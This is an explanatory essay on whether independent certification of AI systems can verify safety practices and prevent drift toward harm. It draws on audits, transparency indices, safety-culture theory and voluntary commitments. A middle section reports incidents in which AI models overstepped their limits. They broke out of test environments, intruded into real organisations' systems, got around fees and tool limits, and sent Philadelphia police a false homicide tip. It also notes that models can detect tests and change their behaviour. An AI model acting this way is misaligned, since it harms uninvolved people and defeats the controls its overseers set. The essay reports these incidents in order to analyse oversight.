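# Ethical certification of AI systems: what it can verify and whether it can prevent drift toward harm

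## What is ethical certification of AI, and how does it differ from responsible-AI practice?

In ethical certification of AI, an independent body checks an AI system, or the company or people behind it, against stated criteria such as fairness or safety, and issues a formal statement if they pass. Similar certificates have long existed for electrical safety, energy efficiency and quality management. They are newer in AI, where companies mostly describe their own safety and ethics work and outsiders have to trust their descriptions.

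Some employers use software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. A candidate ranked near the bottom may wonder whether the tool treats women fairly. She may find only the vendor's published principles, which promise fairness and mention an ethics board. She may find a report from an outside auditor who ran sample applications through the tool and compared how often it shortlisted men and women. Or she may find a certificate, in which a certification body that neither the vendor nor the employer controls attests that the tool met the requirements of a named standard.

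The principles are the public face of **responsible-AI practice**: what an organisation does internally to identify and reduce harm from its AI, through policies, review boards, testing and documentation. The work behind them may be excellent. The trouble, as Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, see it, is that it stays inside the firm and gives outsiders nothing to verify, so buyers can't tell a careful vendor from one that merely uses the same language. (Their paper is a case for certification, published by the Digital Trust Council, and should be read as advocacy.)

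An **audit** is a structured examination of evidence against stated criteria, ending in a finding. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which sets the standard vocabulary, adds that the criteria must exist before the audit starts. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" more narrowly, for a check on outcomes after deployment, and uses "assurance" when the assessor also examines how the company built the system. The ISO/IEC definition covers both kinds of assessment.

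An audit can report results without deciding whether a system passes. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to carry out a bias audit, but the city's consumer and worker protection department, DCWP, tells them that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer can therefore receive a bad result and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other laws against discrimination still apply. By contrast, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that an effective external audit has to reach an outcome, such as pass or fail, so that the people relying on it can act.

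**Certification** goes a step further than the audit. It is a formal statement by an independent body that a system, organisation or person meets specified requirements. In the ISO/IEC scheme, the statement comes only after the collection and evaluation of evidence, a review of whether that work was adequate, and a decision. A company's statement about itself is called a "declaration".

**Conformity assessment** is any procedure that shows whether something meets its requirements, including a company's own declaration. In its worked examples for the EU's AI Act, the European Commission classifies tools that evaluate job candidates under point 4(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. For points 2 to 8 of that list, *Article 43* of the Act prescribes a conformity assessment "based on internal control", which the provider carries out itself. Our hiring tool could therefore complete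 its European conformity assessment without anyone outside the vendor looking at it.

### Who does the assessing

People in this field often use the terms first, second and third party, but not always in the same sense. ISO/IEC calls an assessment first-party if it is done by the provider of the thing being assessed, second-party if it is done by someone with a user's interest in that thing, and third-party if it is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. For the hiring tool, the vendor's own bias team would do a first-party assessment, the employer trying the tool before buying it would do a second-party one, and the certification body would do a third-party one.

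Borderline cases are less intuitive. An outside consultant who runs an internal audit under the vendor's control is still doing first-party work. ISO/IEC list consumer groups and some regulators as second parties because they act for users.

Writers on AI auditing classify auditors differently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts any auditor under contract to the developer as a second party, including the big accounting firms, and reserves "third party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes third-party auditors as ostensibly independent parties engaged specifically for the audit, but notes that some people would not call auditors external if the audited company pays them. Kim and colleagues ask only that the assessor come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system.

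Applicants ordinarily pay for their own certificates, so hardly any certification would count as third-party under the strictest definition. Certification usually follows the ISO/IEC definition, under which a third-party assessor is independent of both the developer and the customer. That definition leaves open how independent an assessor can be of a company that pays it.

### What the certificate is about

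A certificate can apply to an AI system, an organisation or a person, and a reader who confuses these may assume that something was checked when it was not.

For the hiring tool, a system certificate would cover the ranking software, probably one version of it in one kind of use. IEEE CertifAIEd, from the engineers' association IEEE, assesses AI systems against ethics criteria. An organisational certificate would cover the vendor. Many organisational certificates rest on a **management-system standard**, which sets out how an organisation should run its processes, not how its product should behave. ISO/IEC 42001 is the one for AI. A vendor might follow every process in such a standard and still ship a tool that ranks people badly. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the work of an international expert group, people often mistake management-system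 certificates for product certificates. The group wants joint certificates that cover both.

Certificates for people are the easiest to obtain. Finland's public course *Elements of AI* awards one to anybody who completes 90% of the exercises and scores at least half marks on those attempted. That is reasonable for a civics course, but the certificate provides no information about any tool a graduate later builds.

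### Who checks the certifier

Certification typically involves three organisations. A standards body writes the requirements. A certification body audits the company against them and issues the certificate. An accreditation body, usually a national one such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, checks the certification body. This last step is **accreditation**, the formal recognition that a certifier is competent and impartial.

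ISO, the standards body, does not issue certificates and forbids the use of its logo in connection with them, so a company cannot accurately call itself "certified by ISO". ISO's *How to become a certification body* strongly recommends that firms certifying management systems follow a separate standard on how to certify, ISO/IEC 17021-1. DNV, which sells certification, says in *ISO accreditation vs ISO certification* that accreditation audits are typically annual and that a certifier can lose its accredited status. An international association, Global Accreditation Cooperation, sits above the national accreditors.

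Certifiers do not have to be accredited, and ISO tells buyers that one without accreditation is not necessarily disreputable. A certificate for the hiring tool might therefore come from a firm that no accreditation body has checked.

For AI, the steps linking a law to a certificate may also be incomplete. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) traces these steps for fairness: a law requires AI systems to be fair, a standard defines what fairness requires, an assessment procedure sets out how to test each requirement, tools and metrics make the tests possible, and a certifier confirms the result. Without an assessment procedure, two competent auditors can test the same hiring tool in different ways and disagree, and Agarwal and Nene list missing procedures among the gaps they found. The Schwartz Reisman Institute group also reports that people already use general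 guidance, such as the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, as a basis for conformity assessment. Most such documents were never meant for that, and their "requirements" may be much less thorough than those in a proper certification standard.

### Five differences from voluntary governance

**Voluntary governance** means rules and commitments that a company adopts, and can change, without legal compulsion. Certification is often voluntary too, because vendors can choose whether to apply, but once they apply they have less control than they do under voluntary governance.

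One difference between certification and responsible-AI practice is who sets the criteria. A vendor that writes its own fairness policy can pick a definition of fairness that its tool already meets. Under certification, a scheme owner sets the criteria, though ISO/IEC allow almost anyone to be the scheme owner, including a government authority, a trade association or the certification body itself. Setting criteria is harder for ethics than for electrical safety. The Schwartz Reisman Institute group cites a catalogue of more than 170 frameworks for ethical AI, and argues that governments have to settle what certification is meant to achieve because standards committees lack the legitimacy to do it.

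Certification also changes who sees the evidence. Under voluntary governance, the vendor's staff see the test results and the public sees whatever the vendor releases. A certifier sees more than the public does, and the extent of its access determines the assurance level, meaning how much confidence the audit can support. The rejected candidate usually doesn't see the raw evidence in either case, so under certification she relies on the certifier's reading of it instead of the vendor's.

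A vendor can rewrite its own policy overnight, but it can't rewrite a standard alone. ISO/IEC distinguish a certification scheme's "participants", who operate under its rules but have no part in developing, revising or approving them, from its "members", who do. The case for certification is strongest when the certified company is only a participant. But industry puts time and effort into writing standards, so some companies will help draft the rules they later have to meet.

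Certification gives the public less information, in one respect, than an open company might volunteer. ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* directs people to CertSearch, a global database that covers only accredited certificates. Users can confirm that a certificate is valid, who issued it, and whether the issuer is accredited, which makes a false claim easy to catch. The candidate can't learn from it how narrowly the tool passed or what worried the auditor.

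The last difference is what happens after a failure. A vendor that breaks its own policy decides what the consequences are, and may impose none. A certifier can refuse or withdraw a certificate. How much this affects the vendor depends on whether customers value the certificate or the law gives it weight, since a statement of conformity, in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, does not by itself provide any legal guarantee. Even complaints about false claims go first to the certification body that issued the certificate. ISO offers to help the parties talk but doesn't guarantee a resolution.

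### Drift toward harm

All of this describes a certificate on the day it is issued. Afterwards, the system or the company can drift toward harm, moving gradually from an acceptable level of risk to an unacceptable one, often without anybody deciding to accept more harm.

**System drift** is change in how a deployed system behaves, caused by updates, new data or new uses. The hiring tool could drift because its vendor switches to a newer language model. It could also drift because applicants start writing their CVs with chatbots, which gives the tool text quite unlike what the auditor tested it on, or because an employer who bought it to rank warehouse staff starts using it for nurses. The Schwartz Reisman Institute group lists gradual version changes and shifting datasets among the features of AI that fit badly with established certification, which was developed for more static products.

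**Organisational drift** is the gradual loosening of a company's safeguards under commercial or competitive pressure. For example, a vendor that runs a bias test before every release might, when a rival ships faster, start testing only before major releases, and later narrow the definition of "major". Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company can scale back or relocate its internal governance with little outside visibility, and cite Meta's disbanding of its Responsible AI team as an example.

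An AI system can drift even while its maker follows every procedure, because the world around the system has changed. A certifier who only reads the company's procedures could easily miss this. The maker can also drop half its safeguards with no visible effect on the system for months, and a certifier who only tests the system would miss that.

### Where the idea came from

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) is the first substantial academic treatment of the subject. GCRI, the research institute of one co-author, believes it is the first research study of AI certification. Australia's chief scientist had already suggested a "Turing Certification" in 2018, and Malta had opened a government scheme in the summer of 2020, which had received no applications when Cihon and his colleagues wrote.

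They added a theory borrowed from management research, in which certification addresses **information asymmetry**, which means that people inside a company know things about its product that outsiders don't. This makes it hard for outsiders to choose a good supplier and to monitor the one they have chosen. Some of the hidden facts are "credence attributes", which outsiders can establish only through repeated observation or at great cost. Bias is an example, since our candidate can learn almost nothing about it from a single rejection, while a certifier might learn a lot by comparing thousands of rankings. Other facts are "Potemkin attributes", such as whether the vendor tested the tool rigorously before release, which can be discovered only by inspecting the company from the inside. Certification can reveal both kinds, and the prospect of inspection also gives the company a reason to behave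 better, because outsiders can now see its good conduct and give it credit.

Cihon and colleagues also named two ways for this to go wrong:

- *Symbol-substance decoupling*: the certificate is inaccurate, most worryingly because a company holds it without the practice behind it. Their remedies include continuous assessment, independent assessors who gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents, and a high cost of failure.
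- *Means-ends decoupling*: the company really does meet the criteria, but the programme misses its goal. The criteria may be too uniform for local circumstances, may push harm somewhere else, or may be so rigid that they block a better solution. A rule that obliges developers to use a particular demographically diverse dataset, for instance, could hold systems back once better datasets appear.

They then rated each type of programme on both counts. Self-certification of AI systems scored low on matching symbol to substance because of the conflict of interest. Third-party certification of organisations scored high. Third-party certification of systems was rated high in their summary table but medium in their text. No type scored better than medium on reaching its goals, and certificates for individuals scored low on both counts.

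These ratings deserve limited weight because they are the authors' judgements, based on public documents and three interviews about seven programmes. According to the paper, only the Finnish course had a real record of people taking it. The distinction between the two failures is more reliable than the ratings, and drift makes both failures more likely over time. A certificate that was accurate when issued becomes an empty symbol if the tool or its maker changes and nobody checks again, and criteria that once served their purpose can stop serving it as the technology changes. Can an independent certifier verify enough about an AI system and its maker, and keep verifying it, to prevent a drift toward harm that the company's own promises would not prevent?

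## What can outsiders not see about how AI companies handle risk?

Papakonstantinou and colleagues think that, without a certifier, outsiders can find out very little about how AI companies handle risk, and they call the result a "trust gap". Because they and their publisher advocate certification, their three-part diagnosis needs testing on data that other people collected.

First, buyers can't tell careful firms from imitators, even though only the careful firms pay for safety teams and red-teaming (attacking their own systems to find weaknesses).

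Evaluations also tend to cover models rather than deployed systems. Developers publish benchmark scores, refusal rates and fairness metrics, mostly from tests before release. What happens to people depends on who uses the system, for what, and with how much human oversight. The vendor of the hiring tool might publish an excellent fairness score for its ranking model, but that score would not show whether an employer had set the tool to reject nine applicants in ten without anybody reading their CVs. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that capable models increasingly detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, and that tests before release miss any later drift. Airlines in the United States have to report accidents to a federal board, but the country has no standard, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures.

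The argument's last point is that measurement covers avoided harm but not benefit. A hiring tool could pass every bias test and still choose staff no better than chance. Once a firm has shown that its risks are acceptable, nobody presses it to show that its product does any good. None of the ten existing schemes and standards that Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared requires such evidence.

This complaint differs from the other two because often nobody has measured the benefit, so more openness would reveal nothing. By contrast, a vendor usually knows whether it ran a bias test, and it can hide the answer. The demand to measure benefit is also more debatable, since most products, with the obvious exception of medicines, have to be safe to be sold but don't have to be useful. Papakonstantinou and colleagues limit the demand to high-stakes uses, where it is easier to defend.

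### The market for lemons

In a 1970 paper named after "lemons", American slang for bad used cars, the economist George Akerlof described what happens when buyers can't judge quality. Papakonstantinou and colleagues think AI has the same problem. A small example with invented numbers shows how it works.

Suppose a careful AI product is worth 100 to buyers and costs 90 to make, while a careless one is worth 60 and costs 50. Half the products are careful. Buyers can't tell which are careful, so they offer the average value, 80. A careful firm would lose 10 on every sale at that price, so it leaves the market or stops being careful. Buyers then realise that only careless products remain and offer 60. Careless firms still make 10 per sale. Buyers who would have paid more than 90 for a careful product can't get one, though the sale would have benefited both sides.

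If a share *p* of products comes from careful firms, buyers offer 60 + 40*p*, which reaches 90 only when *p* is at least three quarters. Careful firms can therefore stay in the market without a certificate while their share is that high, but they leave once imitators push it lower.

If buyers believe a certificate, certified products sell for 100 and the rest for 60. Getting certified costs a firm *c*, which includes whatever the firm has to do to pass and may differ between the two kinds of firm.

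| | Careful firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per product with no certificate | 0 (it stays out) | 60 − 50 = 10 |
| Profit per product with a certificate | 100 − 90 − *c* = 10 − *c* | 100 − 50 − *c* = 50 − *c* |
| Applies only if | *c* is under 10 | *c* is under 40 |

So the certificate separates the two only if it costs careful firms under 10 and careless firms over 40. An accurate certificate meets the second condition automatically, because 40 is also the difference between what the two products cost to make. To pass honestly, a careless firm would have to do everything a careful firm does, spending that 40 plus the certifier's fee. The certificate fails if there is a cheap way to pass without doing the work. If a consultant can produce convincing paperwork for 5, every careless firm will buy it, buyers will learn to discount the certificate, and careful firms will be back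 where they started with an extra bill. A very thorough audit that costs careful firms 12 also fails, because it drives them out as the imitators did.

For evidence on real investors, Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners. While 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, only 27% thought they had in-house expertise, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is very small (14% of 56 is about eight people), and investors who answer a survey on responsible AI probably care about it more than most. The 73% figure also measures investors' beliefs about financial performance, not actual performance. The low self-ratings are more convincing, since investors have little reason to understate their own competence.

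### What companies publish

Better evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has scored the developers of general-purpose AI models since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risk tests, and 36 concern its release and use. The researchers asked companies to report on themselves. Seven did, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

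The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The latest fall probably overstates how much disclosure declined, because the researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and scored some secretive companies for the first time. Meta's score fell by 29 points, but its two scores are based on different sets of questions. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, one of the three top scorers, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

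Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models after release, and the models' effects. They shared more about safety tests, but often not enough for anyone to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorised answers.

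Transparency scores vary widely between companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney share nothing about their models' data, their risks or the steps taken to reduce those risks. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses do much better. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that they earn around five times as many points as the rest on the inputs to their models. This slightly complicates the lemons story, since buyers with procurement departments may be able to get answers that ordinary consumers can't. Five of the biggest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) score in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one, which is roughly what one would expect if the market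 doesn't reward openness.

Companies earn points on this index for disclosing information, not for good practice, so a developer could in principle score 100 and have a dangerous model. The models scored, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, are also well behind those now in use.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to grading conduct. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a questionnaire to the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators. These are the overall grades and the grades for information sharing that the Future of Life Institute published in July:

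| Company | Overall | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | D- |

The top three companies got their best grades for information sharing, so the experts rated their openness above their safety work. Anthropic's B+ is compatible with its middling place in Wan and colleagues' assessment. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with publishing its system prompts (the standing instructions its models receive) and a specification of how its models should behave. Wan and colleagues also ask where the training data came from and who uses the product, and a company can disclose little about these while being fairly open about the behaviour it wants.

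A low grade is harder to interpret. The experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which could mean that xAI has none or that it has not described one. It was also unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release against executives' wishes. The grade doesn't show whether a company is careless or just discloses little, though a cautious buyer might reasonably treat silence as a bad sign. The grading is also partly private, since each expert chose how to weight the evidence and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

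### What stays hidden at the more open companies

Even a company that publishes a lot leaves out things an assessor would want to know. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these gaps. Many of its authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and might gain from more auditing, but recent events support several of their claims.

Published results rarely describe the conditions of a test in enough detail for outsiders to tell whether the results would hold elsewhere. Sometimes the company itself doesn't know the conditions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which the company told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using, had noticed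 that the machines were online, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

Outsiders also can't tell whether a company softened or withheld its bad results. How often this happens is hard to count, because ten reassuring published tests look the same whether the company ran ten or thirty.

Outsiders also can't see how a company uses unreleased models internally. Such a model can do damage before the public has heard of it, or without ever becoming a product. One of the three intrusions involved a research model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release, which scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. A certificate for a commercial product would not have covered that model. The problem extends beyond Anthropic, and the Future of Life Institute advises OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before a model is widely used inside the company.

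The terms companies set for outside evaluators are usually private as well. Evaluators who get access to non-public information typically sign individually negotiated contracts. Brundage and colleagues say that developers can substantially influence when these assessments happen, what they cover and whether they are published. So when a company announces that outside experts tested its model, readers often can't tell what the experts were allowed to examine or say.

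### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) shows what outsiders do and don't learn when a company volunteers bad news. It covers four kinds of behaviour by Claude models: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around tokens or fees that protected data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

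The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had set to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out forms. Claude wrote that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

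Claude sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18. Anthropic discovered it on September 28 and alerted the police on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), though Anthropic's own report says it notified them on October 8. The public learned of the tip on October 9. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic contacted them, and then found it in their records, marked as spam.

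Most of that delay occurred because Anthropic didn't know what its model had done, not because it was keeping the incident secret. It took 72 days to find out and then about nine days to tell the police. A rule requiring companies to report incidents promptly would have helped only with the nine days. To shorten the 72 days, somebody would have had to check whether Anthropic was monitoring its own tests properly.

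For the other cases, the public has to rely almost entirely on the company's account. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and that it briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It doesn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are decent reasons, but without the names, readers can't ask the organisations whether the impact was minimal.

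This was Anthropic's third report of the kind in about ten weeks, and the earlier two show how incomplete a company's knowledge of its own conduct can be. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that some of its models had escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found the three intrusions, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything.

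The search had also missed a fourth intrusion, from January, which Anthropic reported that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff found it while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, when they came across a set that the first search had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This is fairly good evidence for outside review, since preparing the files for it uncovered an incident.

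Anthropic's interpretation changed as well. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. By September it was calling Claude's actions misaligned. It had edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, and Claude Mythos 5 still attacked. Anthropic deserves credit for running that test and publishing the transcript, but anyone relying on the company's word had a milder account for six weeks.

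When an independent body tests a model, the public may first hear about a failure from that body rather than from the company. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a report on August 4 about its hacking tests of Claude Mythos 5, before Anthropic, the model's developer, had published an account. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute's independence didn't prevent the accident, because the institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time.

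### Why publishing more may not help

In theory, disclosure could solve the lemons problem without a certifier. If careful firms published their test results, buyers could reward them and treat other firms' silence as a warning.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. One is that candour puts a firm at a disadvantage. A firm that documents its system's limitations shows its weaknesses to regulators, competitors and people who might sue it, and a risk that it wrote down and didn't fix can hurt it more than one it never acknowledged. A competitor that says little avoids both problems. In the lemons example, a careful firm earns at most 10 per product, so it does better to keep quiet if candour costs it more than that in lawsuits and lost sales.

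The other reason is that nobody has verified what a company discloses voluntarily. Unless it is likely to be caught lying, a careless firm can publish a report that looks just as good for much less than the 40 that would deter it. Buyers who know this will give less weight to all such reports, including the honest ones.

The Philadelphia case fits the first reason rather well. The tip was among the spam, and if Anthropic had said nothing, the police would probably never have known where it came from. Anthropic spoke up and was publicly rebuked. Google, by contrast, kept quiet after its Gemini model got into the websites of three real companies by guessing during a security test in May. It disclosed nothing until the Wall Street Journal approached it about four months later, according to a report by The Verge that Bot Mutiny summarises. Google says the model stopped each time.

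A company's candour also benefits others. OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search its own records and warn organisations that did not know they had been hacked. OpenAI got little for this beyond Anthropic's public thanks, so companies left to themselves will probably disclose less than is good for everyone.

### The case for some secrecy

Some of the information on this list should stay confidential. Brundage and colleagues want much more outside scrutiny of companies, but they accept that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential. One of the 100 transparency indicators covers how a company protects its models from theft, and a very detailed disclosure could help a thief. Publishing the exact questions in a safety test lets developers train their models to pass it. If the vendor of the hiring tool explained precisely how the tool scores CVs, applicants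 would tailor their CVs to the scoring method.

Raw disclosure can also be useless to the people it is meant for. Few outsiders could do anything with 481 million transcripts, and even with a short technical report, readers may need an expert to judge whether its conclusions follow.

These arguments are good, but they justify only part of what companies keep secret. IBM scored 95 out of 100, although it may have fewer secrets that competitors want than the leading developers do. AI21 Labs published its energy use one year but not the next, which doesn't look like a security decision. It also seems unlikely that a company would put a vulnerable server at risk by revealing how much control it had over an outside evaluator's report.

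Companies can keep records confidential and still show them to selected outsiders. They already open sensitive records to financial auditors, potential buyers of the business and security testers, under strict terms. Brundage and colleagues propose the same for AI. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the auditor's full report, while the public would get a summary or redacted version that states the conclusions, what the auditor covered and how much confidence the findings deserve.

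## Do voluntary governance practices stop companies drifting toward harm?

A company that lets selected outsiders read its records shows them how careful it is today, but it could become less careful next year. Its policies, safety teams and public promises are meant to prevent that. They seem to slow the loosening of safeguards and have sometimes led to better ones, but a company can drop these practices when competition makes them expensive.

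### How safeguards wear away

The best-known account of organisational drift comes from research on industrial accidents. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) described people at work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. Crossing the first puts the organisation out of business, crossing the second gives people more work than they can accept, and crossing the third, the limit of safe practice, can cause an accident.

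Official rules leave people a lot of freedom inside this space, which they use to try small variations in how they work. Rasmussen compared these variations to the random movements of gas molecules. They take on a direction because managers push for lower costs and staff look for ways to do the job with less effort. Both pressures move the organisation away from bankruptcy and overwork, and therefore toward the limit of safe practice.

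People often don't notice this drift, because hazardous systems usually have several defences. If somebody skips one, the others still work and nothing bad happens, so people see the saving but not the lost safety. Meanwhile, somebody in another department may skip a different defence for the same reason. Rasmussen expected defences to degenerate in this way wherever cost pressure dominates.

One of Rasmussen's examples is a ferry that capsized at the Belgian port of Zeebrugge. Different people had made separate decisions about the ship's equipment, truck loads, passenger numbers, timetable and docking procedure. Each was trying to be cost-effective, and none could see how the decisions combined. He thought that preventing the final mistake in such a case wouldn't help much, because another mistake would very likely set off the accident later.

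The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how people come to see greater risk as normal. In a 1996 book, she studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. NASA already knew about a problem with the shuttle's O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers added heat-resistant putty, the shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to view the problem as an acceptable risk. Before Challenger's last launch, engineers warned about the cold but didn't have enough data to persuade the managers.

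Vaughan called this process the **normalisation of deviance**. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary for people who work on patient safety, lists two causes she identified besides schedule pressure: departments kept knowledge to themselves, and staff played down or explained away unwelcome test results. The Field Guide's *The Challenger Launch Decision* explains that she rejected the usual story, in which managers knowingly overrode the engineers to protect the schedule. If she is right, an AI company could drift even if everybody there is sincere about safety.

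The vendor of the hiring tool might drift like this:

1. The vendor starts with three defences: a bias test before every release, a reviewer who reads a sample of rejected CVs, and a rule that employers must check rejections themselves.
2. A rival begins to release updates every week. The engineering manager limits bias tests to major releases. Nothing goes wrong, partly because the reviewer still catches problems.
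3. The finance manager, who believes that the engineers test everything, cuts the reviewer's job.
4. A test finds that the tool ranks women slightly lower. The team blames a small sample and goes ahead. Nobody complains, so the team treats the next gap of that size as normal.
5. A large employer starts rejecting low-ranked applicants automatically, and the vendor doesn't enforce its rule. Many women now lose jobs because of the gap.

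Rasmussen thought that safety campaigns could counter these pressures, but only while the campaigns continued. A wider safety margin may not last either, because people adapt and use it up. He had more hope for showing people where the limit is and letting them practise working near it. That requires good measurement, because he wrote that no control system performs better than its "measuring channel".

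### What would count as evidence of drift?

A broken rule is weak evidence of drift, which consists of many changes that mostly go in the same direction. Rasmussen pointed out that people practically never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can go on strike by following them exactly.

An outsider could check an AI company for drift by looking for a widening gap between its promises and its actions, or for revisions that mostly weaken its rules. The safety team might lose staff or the power to stop a release. The company might also reinterpret worrying test results until they no longer require action.

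Researchers developed the theory largely by working backwards from disasters. Organisations that drifted without causing a disaster, or that drifted and recovered, rarely attract an investigation. The theory is therefore a better guide to how drift happens than to how often it does.

### Do companies keep their promises?

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight promises to the US government, which the White House published as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Nine more companies signed over the following year. Nobody set up a mechanism to check whether the companies kept these promises, which included testing their systems before release, protecting the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and helping outsiders report security flaws.

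*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point only where the material it had published by the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. (The main text of the paper gives 22.9%, but with 11 of the 16 companies on zero and none on full marks, the average can't be above 21%.)

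A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. Companies averaged only 34% for helping outsiders report flaws, and eight scored zero. Those low scores are harder to excuse because the questions were about rewards for people who find flaws, and such rewards only work if people know about them.

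The highest average score, 92%, was for watermarks and other ways to label AI-made content, but half the companies made no images or audio and so got the relevant points automatically. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise those models.

This study can't show drift, because it measured the companies only once. It also can't show that the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices fitted the promises better. The promises were also vaguely worded, and two researchers who scored every item separately agreed only 76% of the time before discussing their differences.

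Companies made tougher promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Signatories agreed to define intolerable levels of risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below those levels (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). The text of the commitments also allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons (UK and Republic of Korea governments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

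The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that as of February 2025 most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, hadn't fulfilled every part of the promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, published that November, reports that four more companies had joined and that eight of the 20 had still not published a safety framework.

Most existing frameworks are weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them against risk management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practices of all its peers would already score 54%, though the low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also found many commitments too vague for anyone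 to determine whether the company had kept them, so a company can drift a long way without breaking its commitments.

### Who can stop a release?

Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team, Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division, and OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its alignment and safety work under commercial pressure. These changes are consistent with drift but don't prove it. A company that closes a central ethics team may have stopped doing the work, or it may have moved the specialists into product teams, where they might have more influence. To tell which, an outsider would need to know what the team could block before it closed, how often it did so, who could overrule it, and who has that power now.

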